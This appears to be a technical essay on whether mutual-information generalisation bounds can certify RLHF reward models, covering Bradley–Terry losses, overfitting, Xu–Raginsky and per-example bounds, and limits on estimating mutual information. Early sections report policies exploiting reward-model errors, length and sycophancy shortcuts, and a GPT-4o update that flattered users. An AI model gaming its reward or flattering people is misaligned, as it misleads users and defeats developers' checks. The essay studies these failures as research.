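# Mutual-information generalisation bounds as certificates for reward models trained on human preferences

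## Reward models, overfitting and what a certificate must show

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a trained model can perform on new data than on its training data. One family of these, mutual-information bounds, rests on the idea that a model that carries little information about its particular training examples cannot have fitted their quirks very closely. Xu and Raginsky (2017) gave the idea its standard form in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*.

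A reward model is a network that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it on records of which outputs people preferred, then train the AI system to score highly. If the reward model has overfitted the human judgements, the system learns the reward model's mistakes. A mutual-information bound could in principle guard against this by serving as a certificate, that is, a computed upper limit on the reward model's average error on new judgements, with a stated confidence.

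### From comparisons to a policy

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can follow instructions. Next they collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response the annotator preferred. In the last step, policy optimisation, the language model (now called the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Annotators don't need to read anything during this step. Most developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

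A check on a reward model is most useful just before optimisation begins, because after that the score rises whether the responses are improving or merely exploiting errors in the reward model. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the score keeps rising while quality, as measured by people or independent tests, peaks and then declines. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a public example. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the resulting model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The example is not an exact match, since thumbs ratings are not comparisons and OpenAI blamed several changes acting together. But the company reported that its offline evaluations "generally looked good", and it started to withdraw the update only after three days of public use.

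### The Bradley–Terry model and two losses

Almost all reward models of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, called the margin. Adding 100 to every score leaves the margin unchanged, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and defends the Bradley–Terry model as a source of a simple loss rather than a full account of why people's preferences vary.

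Training lowers the average log loss over the comparisons. The log loss on one comparison is −ln sigmoid(m), which equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the model scores the annotator's preferred response above the rejected one. The cruder 0–1 ranking loss is 0 when the preferred response has the higher score and 1 otherwise.

| Margin of the preferred response | Probability given to the annotator's choice | Log loss | 0–1 loss |
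|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 1 |

The log loss is unbounded (a margin of −30 gives a loss of about 30), so it is awkward to use in theorems that need a bounded loss. The 0–1 loss never exceeds 1, and it is easy to interpret because its average is the share of comparisons that the reward model ranks wrongly. However, it does not measure the size of a mistake.

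### Training risk, population risk and the gap

Let S = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) be a training set of n comparisons that a developer draws independently from some source, and let w be the weights of a reward model. Following Xu and Raginsky, with ℓ(w, z) for the loss of w on a comparison z:

- The training risk is the average of ℓ(w, Zᵢ) over the n training comparisons.
- The population risk is the expected value of ℓ(w, Z) for a new comparison Z from the same source.
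- The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the training risk.

Suppose two reward models are trained on the same 10,000 comparisons and evaluated with the 0–1 loss. Model A misranks 1,500 of the training comparisons, a training risk of 0.15, but would misrank 30 per cent of new ones, so its generalisation gap is 0.15. Model B misranks 2,700 of the training comparisons and would misrank 28 per cent of new ones, so its gap is 0.01. B has a much higher training risk than A but is slightly more accurate on new comparisons.

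A developer can compute a reward model's training risk exactly but can never observe its population risk. The population risk is the training risk plus the gap, so a certificate only needs to add an upper limit on the gap. A small gap alone doesn't make a reward model good, since a model that scores responses at random has a risk of about 0.5 on any data and a gap of zero.

### Three faults called overfitting

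In the textbook sense, overfitting is a large gap between performance on the training data and performance on new data. Reward models can easily overfit because the networks are large and human labels are scarce. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two public collections, PRISM (57,900 comparisons) and Community Alignment (137,000). They adjusted 22.5 million weights, nearly 400 for each comparison in PRISM. After one pass through the data (one epoch), the models ranked 65 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly on PRISM and 72 per cent on Community Alignment. After three epochs, accuracy had fallen to 63 and 69 per cent. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial language model, reports a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch", and *RLBFF* (2025) treats it as common knowledge that Bradley–Terry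 models overfit after one epoch.

The rule has exceptions. *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites several projects that got strong results from two or more epochs, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found no significant fall in held-out accuracy after five epochs. Stopping early also does not always prevent over-optimisation. In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs. The experimenters kept the version with the lowest held-out loss, but a policy optimised against it still over-optimised within a few thousand steps.

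A drop of two or three points in held-out accuracy also understates the gap, because training accuracy is rising at the same time. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each collection, so that 20 had trained on any given comparison and five had not. For each comparison, they subtracted the probability that the five gave to the annotator's choice from the probability that the 20 gave to it. The average of this difference over the whole collection estimates a generalisation gap, with one minus the probability as the loss. For most comparisons, the annotator's choice had a high probability whether or not the models had trained on the comparison. Strongly memorised comparisons were rare, so the average can hide them.

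Overfitting can also mean that a reward model has memorised wrong labels. Annotators misread and misclick, and the log loss favours agreement with the recorded label even when it is wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) splits the expected loss into a part for the true preference and a part for the erroneous one, and shows that the erroneous part dominates the direction of training where errors are likely. This kind of overfitting does increase the generalisation gap. Suppose that 10 per cent of labels are random flips. No reward model can then have a population risk below 0.10 on labels from that source, so one that has memorised every flip and reached a training risk of zero has a gap of at least 0.10.

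Bad labels in the training set do not always do much harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment in which half the training labels were arbitrary. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 0.757, against 0.843 with the original labels and 0.532 when every label was random. A few errors that all favour the same kind of harmful answer are more worrying. Fifty such errors among 10,000 comparisons, if memorised, lower the training risk by only 0.005, which no bound on the generalisation gap will detect, but policy optimisation may well lead the policy to give that kind of answer.

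The remaining fault is reliance on a spurious feature, which correlates with human preference but is not what people value. Length is the best-known example. If annotators pick the longer response in 60 per cent of comparisons from some source, a reward model that scores responses by word count has a population risk of 0.40 and a training risk of about 0.40. The gap is zero apart from sampling noise, however few comparisons the developer has. A policy trained against this reward model will write longer and longer answers, yet testing the reward model on more comparisons from the same source would not reveal any overfitting.

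Real reward models are less extreme, but they also learn shortcuts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces the problem to the label, which records which answer won but not why, so the model must rely on patterns across the dataset. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) lists length and sycophancy among the shortcuts documented in earlier studies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators tend to favour longer answers and answers that match their own beliefs, and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), three reward models with 8 billion parameters had rank correlations between score and length of 0.27 to 0.37.

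A longer answer is sometimes better, so a correlation of that size does not prove a fault. A study cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* found that two ways of suppressing the correlation with length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. Whether the correlation is spurious depends on the prompt, and the labels alone are not enough to determine it.

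These faults can also occur together. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied on length and compliance most heavily when judging unseen comparisons, and memorised the training comparisons that broke the pattern. Their analysis is correlational, so it cannot establish the mechanism. If they are right, the generalisation gap in such a model comes from the memorised exceptions, and the crude reliance on length and compliance that a policy will exploit contributes nothing to it.

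### Measuring information with coin flips

Mutual-information bounds use four ideas from information theory, all of which can be illustrated with a coin. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome X: H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, or one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.325 nats, because a guess of heads is usually right.

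Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result, X, over a noisy line that reverses the message one time in ten. The listener receives the message Y. The listener's uncertainty about X is H(X) = 0.693 nats before the message arrives and H(X|Y) = 0.325 nats afterwards. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when the two variables are independent.

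The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as P puts more probability where Q has little. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from the one they would have if they were independent. In the noisy-line example, each of the two matching pairs has probability 0.45 and each of the two mismatched pairs has probability 0.05. If X and Y were independent, all four would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats, as before.

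If the listener passes the message on over a second line with the same fault, the final message Z disagrees with the coin 18 per cent of the time, and I(X;Z) is 0.222 nats. In general, processing a message can lose information about its origin but cannot add any. This is the data-processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

In learning, the training set S takes the place of the coin and the learned weights W take the place of the message. Anything a developer computes from the weights alone, such as scores on a fixed list of responses, carries at most I(S;W) nats about the training set. Suppose a reward model memorises 10,000 labels that are pure coin flips, so that anyone could read them back from the weights. Then I(S;W) is at least 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,931 nats. The training risk is zero and the population risk is 0.5. By contrast, a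 reward model that learns from its data only whether longer or shorter responses tend to win carries at most one bit. Xu and Raginsky proved that the expected gap between training and population risk must be small when I(S;W) is small compared with n, so the one-bit model has almost no gap. A policy can still exploit that model without limit, because it scores responses only by length.

KL divergence has a second use in RLHF, as the measure of how far policy optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a model in which the true improvement from optimisation grows roughly as the square root of either K, the permitted divergence in nats, or ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. For 300,000 comparisons ln M is about 12.6, so beyond a divergence of that order,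 further optimisation brings little or no true improvement. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human annotators.

### Four requirements

A bound can be correct and still not help a developer decide whether to go ahead with policy optimisation. To serve as a certificate, it must meet four requirements.

1. The developer can compute it. A developer has one training set, one training procedure and one set of learned weights, perhaps with the budget for a few repeat runs. I(S;W) is a property of the whole joint distribution of training sets and weights, and the source of the comparisons is unknown.

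2. It holds for the model actually trained. The basic theorem of Xu and Raginsky limits an average over all the training sets that the source might have produced, and in that average a gap of 0.10 in one run cancels a gap of −0.10 in another. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, distinguish such guarantees in expectation from two stronger kinds. PAC-Bayes bounds hold with high probability over the training set, but for the average model that a randomised procedure would return. Single-draw bounds hold with high probability for the one model it did return, and that is the model the policy will face.

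3. It is not vacuous. Guessing gives a ranking error of 0.5, so a limit of 0.55 is worthless however rigorous the proof. The room for slack is small. At their best, the reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues misranked 35 per cent of held-out comparisons on PRISM and 28 per cent on Community Alignment, so a limit on the population risk would have had to come within 15 and 22 percentage points of the truth to beat guessing at all. Beating the word count is harder still.

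4. It concerns the quantity that matters for the policy. Population risk refers to new comparisons from the old source, whereas an optimised policy writes responses of its own, which, as Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, stress, can drift to where the reward model is less reliable. Even without any drift, average ranking error can be the wrong measure. Suppose that a reward model ranks 99 of 100 responses perfectly and gives the worst one the highest score. It misranks 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs, an error of 2 per cent, and a developer who always picks the top-scoring response gets the worst one every time.

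## The Xu–Raginsky bound and how much information it allows

Let G be the expected generalisation gap of a reward model, averaged over every training set of n comparisons that the source might have supplied and over any randomness in training. Xu and Raginsky proved that

|G| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / n).

The constant σ measures how widely the loss can vary. For a loss that always lies between a and b, it is (b − a)/2. The theorem requires the comparisons to be independent draws from one source, but it has no conditions on the network's architecture, number of weights or training algorithm. These affect the bound only through I(S;W).

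### The proof

The proof compares a reward model's loss on its own training set with its loss on a training set that had no influence on it. Let g(s,w) be the population risk of weights w minus their average loss on training set s. When S and W come from the same training run, the expected value of g(S,W) is G. If S is replaced with a fresh training set S′ from the same source, the expected value of g(S′,W) is zero, because S′ is independent of W. Since I(S;W) is the KL divergence of the distribution of (S,W) from that of (S′,W), the theorem follows if a small KL divergence forces the two expected values of g to be close.

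**Step 1: the Donsker–Varadhan formula.** For any distributions P and Q and any function F for which the right-hand side is finite,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − ln E_Q[e^F].

To see why, multiply each probability under Q by e^F and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call the new distribution R. A line of algebra shows that the left-hand side exceeds the right-hand side by exactly KL(P‖R), which is never negative. Taking P as the paired distribution, Q as the unpaired one and F as λg, where λ is any number, gives

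I(S;W) ≥ λG − ln E[e^(λg(S′,W))].

**Step 2: the subgaussian assumption.** The last term could be enormous, because the exponential magnifies rare large values of g. Xu and Raginsky rule this out by assuming that the loss is subgaussian. A random quantity U is σ-subgaussian if ln E[e^(λ(U − E[U]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, so that its extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any quantity confined to the range from a to b qualifies with σ = (b − a)/2. Averaging n independent losses shrinks σ to σ/√n, so for any fixed weights w,

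ln E[e^(λg(S′,w))] ≤ λ²σ²/2n.

The limit is the same for all weights, so it still holds after averaging over W.

**Step 3: the quadratic in λ.** Together, the two steps give

I(S;W) ≥ λG − λ²σ²/2n for every λ.

The right-hand side is a parabola in λ with maximum nG²/(2σ²) at λ = nG/σ². So I(S;W) is at least nG²/(2σ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

Xu and Raginsky apply the formula to the training risk, whereas Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues apply it to the gap, as here. The difference matters in step 2 because population risk varies from one set of weights to another, and this variation does not shrink as n grows. Subtracting the training risk from the population risk removes that variation.

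### An earlier result about data exploration

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, had already proved the inequality for a different problem, in which an analyst computes many statistics from one dataset and reports the most striking. In one of their examples, a scientist has data on 1,000 people and 2,000 genes and reports the gene whose activity correlates most strongly with weight loss. The correlation will usually be weaker in a second study, because the scientist chose the gene for a correlation that was partly due to chance.

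Let φ₁, …, φₘ be the candidate estimates, μ₁, …, μₘ their true values and T the number of the one that the analyst reports. Russo and Zou proved that

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 I(T;φ)).

If each estimate is an average over n independent observations, σ becomes σ/√n and the formula has the same form as Xu and Raginsky's. Russo and Zou's result required a finite list of candidates. Xu and Raginsky extended it to infinite sets, such as all possible weights of a network, and replaced information about the candidates' training risks with information about the training set. This replacement can only loosen the bound, but it makes the information easier to analyse. Catoni had published a similar bound about a decade earlier, according to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, but it attracted less attention.

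In some cases the inequality is almost exact. If the candidates are m independent normal variables with mean zero and the analyst reports the largest, then I(T;φ) is ln m and the bound is σ√(2 ln m). The expected maximum approaches this bound as m grows.

The bound is also useful for simple choices among reward models. Suppose a developer has 20 finished reward models and picks the one that makes the fewest ranking errors on 50,000 comparisons not used to train any of them. The choice carries at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, of information about those comparisons. On average, then, the selected model's error rate on them understates its population risk by at most √(3/100,000), or 0.55 percentage points. Training a reward model involves choosing from far more candidates, since they include all the weights the training procedure could produce.

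### What 50,000 comparisons allow

For the 0–1 ranking loss σ is 1/2, and the theorem becomes

|G| ≤ √(I(S;W) / 2n).

The loss in the theorem can differ from the one that training minimises, so a developer can apply the theorem to the ranking errors of a reward model trained with the log loss.

With 50,000 comparisons, the bound limits the expected gap to 5 percentage points only if I(S;W) is at most 2 × 50,000 × 0.05² = 250 nats. That is about 361 bits for the whole training set, or 0.007 bits per comparison. For a limit of 2.5 points, I(S;W) can be at most 62.5 nats.

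The same 250 nats can produce a small or a large generalisation gap, depending on how the model uses them. If the labels are fair coin flips and the model memorises 361 of them, it gets those 361 right instead of half of them, which lowers its training risk by only 0.36 percentage points. If instead a developer makes e^250 models that all guess at random, independently of one another, and keeps the one that best fits the training set, this choice also carries about 250 nats. The selected model misranks roughly 45 per cent of the training comparisons and 50 per cent of new ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. The bound has to cover both cases, so it is accurate for the second but more than ten times too large for the first.

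At the other extreme, a model could store every label. If the labels are balanced and independent, they alone contribute 50,000 × ln 2, or about 34,700 nats, and the limit on the expected gap is 0.59. More data would not lower this limit, because n cancels out and leaves √(ln 2 / 2). If the labels are coin flips, the true gap is 0.5.

The bound becomes vacuous long before that. It can show that a reward model with a training risk of 0.25 beats guessing only if it limits the generalisation gap to less than 0.25. With 50,000 comparisons, this requires the mutual information to be below 6,250 nats, or about 0.18 bits per comparison.

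The log loss needs one more step, because it has no upper limit. A developer can clip the margins, replacing any margin above B with B and any below −B with −B. The largest possible loss is then ln(1 + e^B) and the smallest is ln(1 + e^(−B)). The difference between them is exactly B, so σ = B/2 and

|G| ≤ B√(I(S;W) / 2n).

If B = 5, then 250 nats allow an expected gap of up to 0.25 in the log loss. This is a wide margin, since a model that gives every response an even chance of winning has a log loss of 0.693. To lower the limit to 0.05, the information could be at most 10 nats. A larger B brings the clipped loss closer to the original loss but loosens the bound in proportion.

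For the 0–1 loss, some of the slack comes from the subgaussian assumption, which treats every loss as if it varied as much as a fair coin. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive a sharper form. Let r̂ be the expected training risk and r the expected population risk, with r̂ no greater than r. Then

d(r̂‖r) ≤ I(S;W)/n,

where d(r̂‖r) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities r̂ and r. When the training risk is zero, this simplifies to r ≤ 1 − e^(−I(S;W)/n). For the model that stores 50,000 coin-flip labels, the limit on population risk is now exactly 0.5, which is correct.

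The improvement is large for models that make no training errors. Such a model can contain 2,565 nats of information about its training data and still have an expected population risk of at most 5 per cent. But human annotators' labels are rarely that easy to predict. If the training risk is 0.28 and the developer wants to show that the population risk is at most 0.33, the allowance rises only from 250 nats to 291.

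*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out that for some algorithms, such as stochastic gradient descent with suitable step sizes, I(S;W) can grow as slowly as ln n, in which case the bound tends to zero as the training set grows. This is a reason to expect small generalisation gaps with enough data, but 50,000 comparisons may not be enough. If the information is c ln n for some constant c, it stays within 250 nats at that size only when c is 23 or less. In simple statistical models, c grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and a reward model may have millions.

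### From the average run to a single run

All these figures are averages over training sets and training runs, but a developer has a single reward model to approve. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel in the average, though this is easy to fix. Xu and Raginsky also proved a bound on the expected absolute gap, which for ranking errors is √((I(S;W) + ln 2) / 2n). For a 5-point gap, using this bound lowers the allowed information from 250 nats to 249.3.

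Rare failures are much harder to rule out. A training procedure might return the same fixed weights with probability 0.95 and otherwise memorise 50,000 coin-flip labels. Its average gap would be only 2.5 percentage points, but one developer in 20 would get a reward model with a training risk of zero and a population risk of 0.5.

Markov's inequality is the simplest way to turn an average into a statement about one run. If the average size of the gap is A, the chance of a gap above α is at most A/α. For 95 per cent confidence that the gap is at most 5 points, the average must therefore be at most 0.25 points. At n = 50,000, the Xu–Raginsky bound guarantees this only if I(S;W) + ln 2 is at most 0.625. Since ln 2 is 0.693, even a model that ignores its training data would not meet this condition.

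Xu and Raginsky's Theorem 3 is better. It guarantees a gap of at most α with probability at least 1 − β if the number of comparisons is

n = (8σ²/α²)(I(S;W)/β + ln(2/β)).

With σ = 1/2, α = 0.05 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is 800 × (20 × I(S;W) + 3.69). Setting this equal to 50,000 gives I(S;W) = 2.94 nats. So a 5-point limit that holds with 95 per cent probability allows only about 3 nats of information, as much as in a choice among about 19 equally likely options.

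The factor of 20 arises because the proof considers 20 separate developers, each training a reward model on an independent training set. A monitor picks the model with the largest gap, positive or negative. Together the models carry 20 × I(S;W) nats about the 20 training sets, and the monitor's choice adds at most ln 40, since there are 20 models and two possible signs. By the argument behind the basic theorem, applied to the monitor's pick, the expected size of the largest gap is at most √((20 × I(S;W) + ln 40) / 2n). But if each run had more than a 5 per cent chance of a gap above 5 points, at least one of the 20 would exceed 5 points more than half the time, and the expected largest gap would be above 2.5 points. With 50,000 comparisons and 2.94 nats per model, the upper limit is 2.5 points, so the chance of a gap above 5 points cannot exceed 5 per cent.

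Other proofs allow somewhat more information. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) shows that the probability of a gap above α is less than (I + 1)/(2nα² − 1), with I in bits. This allows 11.4 bits, or 7.9 nats. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives a bound that allows about 12.3 nats. The derivation is simpler, but for mutual information the inequality is no tighter than the best earlier one.

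| What the limit covers, for a ranking gap of 5 points and n = 50,000 | Largest information allowed |
|---|---|
| The average gap (Xu and Raginsky) | 250 nats |
| The average size of the gap, ignoring sign (Xu and Raginsky) | 249.3 nats |
| One run, with 95% probability (Xu and Raginsky) | 2.9 nats |
| One run, with 95% probability (Bassily and colleagues) | 7.9 nats |
| One run, with 95% probability (Liu and colleagues) | 12.3 nats |

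The limit of 12.3 nats cannot be raised much. If the developer who keeps the best of e^250 random guessers does so in only one run out of 20, and returns fixed weights in the other 19, I(S;W) is about 12.5 nats, but the gap is still about 5 points in 5 per cent of runs. Any valid theorem that uses only I(S;W) has to account for this procedure.

Bassily and colleagues proved the general point with a more extreme learner. It has a long list of subsets, each covering at most half of all possible inputs. If every training input falls inside one of them, the learner returns a rule that is right on that subset and wrong everywhere else. Otherwise it returns a rule that is always right. Its training error is always zero, but with probability at least 1/n its true error is at least 50 per cent. Identifying the subset takes about n bits, but the learner has to do this so rarely that the average information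 is only a few bits, however large n is.

This problem arises because mutual information is itself an average over runs. Liu and colleagues also recover a bound based on maximal leakage, which measures the most that seeing the weights could help anyone guess any fact about the training set. For ranking errors, the probability of a gap of α or more is at most 2e^(L − 2nα²), where L is the leakage in nats. Keeping the gap below 5 points with 95 per cent confidence then allows 246 nats of leakage, almost as much information as the theorem about averages allows.

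But a real training procedure is likely to leak far more than that. When training is deterministic, L is the logarithm of the number of different models it could return. There are 2^50,000 ways to label 50,000 comparisons. If each leads to different weights, the leakage is at least 34,700 nats.

### Infinite information and the per-example bound

For many training procedures, I(S;W) is infinite. Suppose the data and the weights are continuous and training is deterministic, so that the same training set always produces the same weights. Knowing S then reveals every decimal place of W, and infinitely many of those digits could not have been predicted without S. The Xu–Raginsky bound is therefore infinite, whatever the true gap.

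I(S;W) is infinite even for a simple learner in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019). The learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance v by averaging n observations, and its loss is the squared distance between that estimate and a new observation. The true generalisation gap is 2v/n, which is tiny when n is large.

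Adding some randomness to a learner does not always make I(S;W) finite. Bu and colleagues consider another learner that has to choose a direction on a circle. With probability 5 per cent it returns the direction that fits the data best, and otherwise it returns a random one. The gap is then a twentieth of what it would be if the learner always returned the best fit, but I(S;W) remains infinite because the learner still sometimes returns an exact function of the data. Randomly shuffling the training examples does not make the information finite either, because a given training set can produce only as many values of the weights as there are orders. A developer has to blur the weights themselves, for example by adding continuous noise or using the Gibbs algorithm, which draws weights at random, with higher probability for those with lower training risk.

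Comparisons consist of text, and a computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits, so both are discrete and the information in a reward model is finite. It can still be too large for the bound to be useful. If different training sets nearly always lead to different weights, then I(S;W) under deterministic training is close to the entropy of the entire training set, including all the prompts and responses. At a modest 100 bits per comparison, the bound on the expected ranking gap would be 5.9, but no gap can exceed 1.

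Bu and colleagues avoid the infinity by measuring what the weights reveal about one training example at a time. Their bound is

|G| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ² I(W;Zᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the n examples. The proof splits the gap into n parts, one for each training comparison, and applies the Xu–Raginsky argument to each part as if it were a training set of size one.

When the examples are independent, the individual-sample bound is never worse than the Xu–Raginsky bound, because the terms I(W;Zᵢ) sum to at most I(S;W) and the average of their square roots is at most the square root of their average. Sometimes the sum is much smaller than I(S;W). For example, if the weights record only whether two coin-flip labels agree, they carry one bit of information about the pair but none about either label alone.

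For the learner that estimates a mean, I(W;Zᵢ) is ½ ln(n/(n − 1)), which is about 0.00001 nats when n = 50,000. The bound is now finite but still loose. With a variance of 1, it is about 0.0063, while the true gap is 0.00004.

The allowance for a reward model is no larger than before. If every comparison contributes equally, an expected ranking gap of 5 points allows 0.005 nats per comparison, which is 250 nats divided by 50,000. A model that stores every label separately carries ln 2 nats about each, so its limit is still 0.59. The gain comes only from leaving out information about combinations of comparisons. I(W;Zᵢ) is also easier to estimate than I(S;W), though Bu and colleagues estimated it only for a classifier with two weights, which they trained 5,000 times.

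Information about combinations of training examples can greatly affect the generalisation gap in a single run. Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022), in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, prove that no per-example bound can guarantee a small gap for one trained model. In their counterexample, the inputs are strings of bits, and a model is a way of dividing all possible strings into groups of n, the size of the training set. The learner chooses at random among the divisions in which the training set forms one of the groups. The loss on a string is 0 if its group contains an even number of ones, and 1 if the number is odd.

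All the training strings are in the same group, so they all have the same loss, and the training risk is either 0 or 1. The other groups are odd about half the time, so the population risk is close to 0.5. In about half of all runs, the training risk is 0 even though the model performs no better than chance on new data. In the other half, the training risk is 1, so the generalisation gaps of about 0.5 and −0.5 cancel in the average.

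A single training string carries no information about which division the learner chose, because every string belongs to exactly one group in every division. So I(W;Zᵢ) is zero for every i, and so is the per-example bound. This is correct for the expected gap, but the actual gap is at least 0.25 with probability at least 1/2. The total I(S;W) is large, so the example does not contradict Theorem 3. Harutyunyan and colleagues obtain single-run bounds from information about pairs of examples, but these are loose, and their dependence on 1/β is not logarithmic, as it would be in a high-probability bound.

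A developer who wants to certify the model from a single run can use the total information, but for ordinary training this is infinite or far above 12 nats. The per-example information may be finite and small, but it gives no reliable guarantee about that particular model.

### Recent tightenings

Much of the later work replaces I(S;W) with conditional mutual information (CMI), which measures how much the weights reveal about which example from each of n pairs was used in training. A coin flip chooses the example from each pair, so CMI is at most n ln 2 nats, even when training is deterministic. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) tightens the bounds by randomly projecting the weights into fewer dimensions and rounding them. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) also aims to sharpen CMI bounds.

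CMI removes the infinity, but the value can still be too large. If a model lets an observer identify every training comparison, CMI reaches its maximum of n ln 2, and the basic CMI bound for a loss between 0 and 1, √(2 × CMI / n), is 1.18. The single-run problem also returns when the information about each coin flip is measured given only that flip's own pair. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that their counterexample rules out any single-run bound of this kind. It does not rule out bounds based on all n pairs, because an observer who knows all the pairs can usually work out every coin flip in the example.

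Liu and colleagues tighten the inequalities for several other measures of dependence, including the squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon divergences. Their inequality for the χ²-divergence, which emphasises rare runs where the learned weights depend heavily on the data, only matches the best earlier one. But in examples where the learner adds normal or Laplace noise to its output, a χ²-divergence bound can be strictly tighter than the maximal-leakage bound. They leave open which measure would suit a given application, and say that the tightness of their bounds for practical algorithms still needs to be investigated numerically.

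## Estimating how much a reward model reveals about its training data

A developer needs an upper limit on I(S;W) to apply the Xu–Raginsky bound, but one training run provides only one draw of the pair (S,W). For example, a procedure that returns the same weights regardless of the data has I(S;W) = 0, but the developer could not tell this from one run.

### Estimates from the weights

Suppose that the developer can repeat the whole process N times, with a new training set each time. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on what any analysis of such repeats can establish. Let B be a rule that turns N independent draws of a pair (X,Y) into a number. Suppose that B is a reliable lower limit, so that whatever the distribution of (X,Y), B is at most I(X;Y) with probability at least 0.99. Then for every distribution and every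 N of at least 50,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 0.96.

Each sample used to estimate the mutual information between a reward model's weights and its training data is a complete training run. With 100 runs, a reliable lower bound on this information will almost never exceed 14.2 nats, even if the true value is in the thousands. A developer would need about 10^53 runs to certify that the weights contain at least 250 nats of information about the training data.

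The proof uses the fact that mutual information cannot exceed entropy. It starts with a distribution that has a huge number of possible outcomes and sets M to some large multiple of N². A second distribution keeps the probabilities of the M most likely outcomes and spreads the remaining probability evenly over M others. It has 2M outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2M), which is 2 ln N plus a constant. But N draws from either distribution will rarely contain the same unlikely outcome twice, so the two samples will usually have the same pattern of repeats. A rule that gave a large value for the first distribution would also give it for the second, where it would be too high.

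A certificate needs an upper limit on the information, so lower limits are of no use even when they are accurate. This rules out the most popular neural estimators. MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula from the proof of the Xu–Raginsky theorem:

I(S;W) ≥ E[F(S,W)] − ln E[e^(F(S′,W))].

MINE trains a neural network F to maximise the right-hand side. Only the best possible F gives equality, so an imperfect network underestimates the mutual information.

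Sampling error also makes the estimate less reliable, because rare events can dominate the average of an exponential. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of not occurring in N draws. If F takes its largest value, F_max, in that event, the event adds e^(F_max)/N to the average in the second term. McAllester and Stratos show that an estimate which allows for such a missed event cannot exceed ln N, or 4.6 nats after 100 runs. An estimate that ignores the possibility can be larger, but is then not a reliable lower limit. Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that a moderate number of samples was enough for an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value.

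A developer who treated a lower limit on the mutual information as its true value could badly underestimate the generalisation gap. With 14.2 nats and n = 50,000, the formula for the ranking loss limits the expected gap to √(14.2/100,000), or 1.2 percentage points. After 100 runs, the developer would get a figure no higher than this even if the reward model had memorised 50,000 random labels and had a true gap of 50 points.

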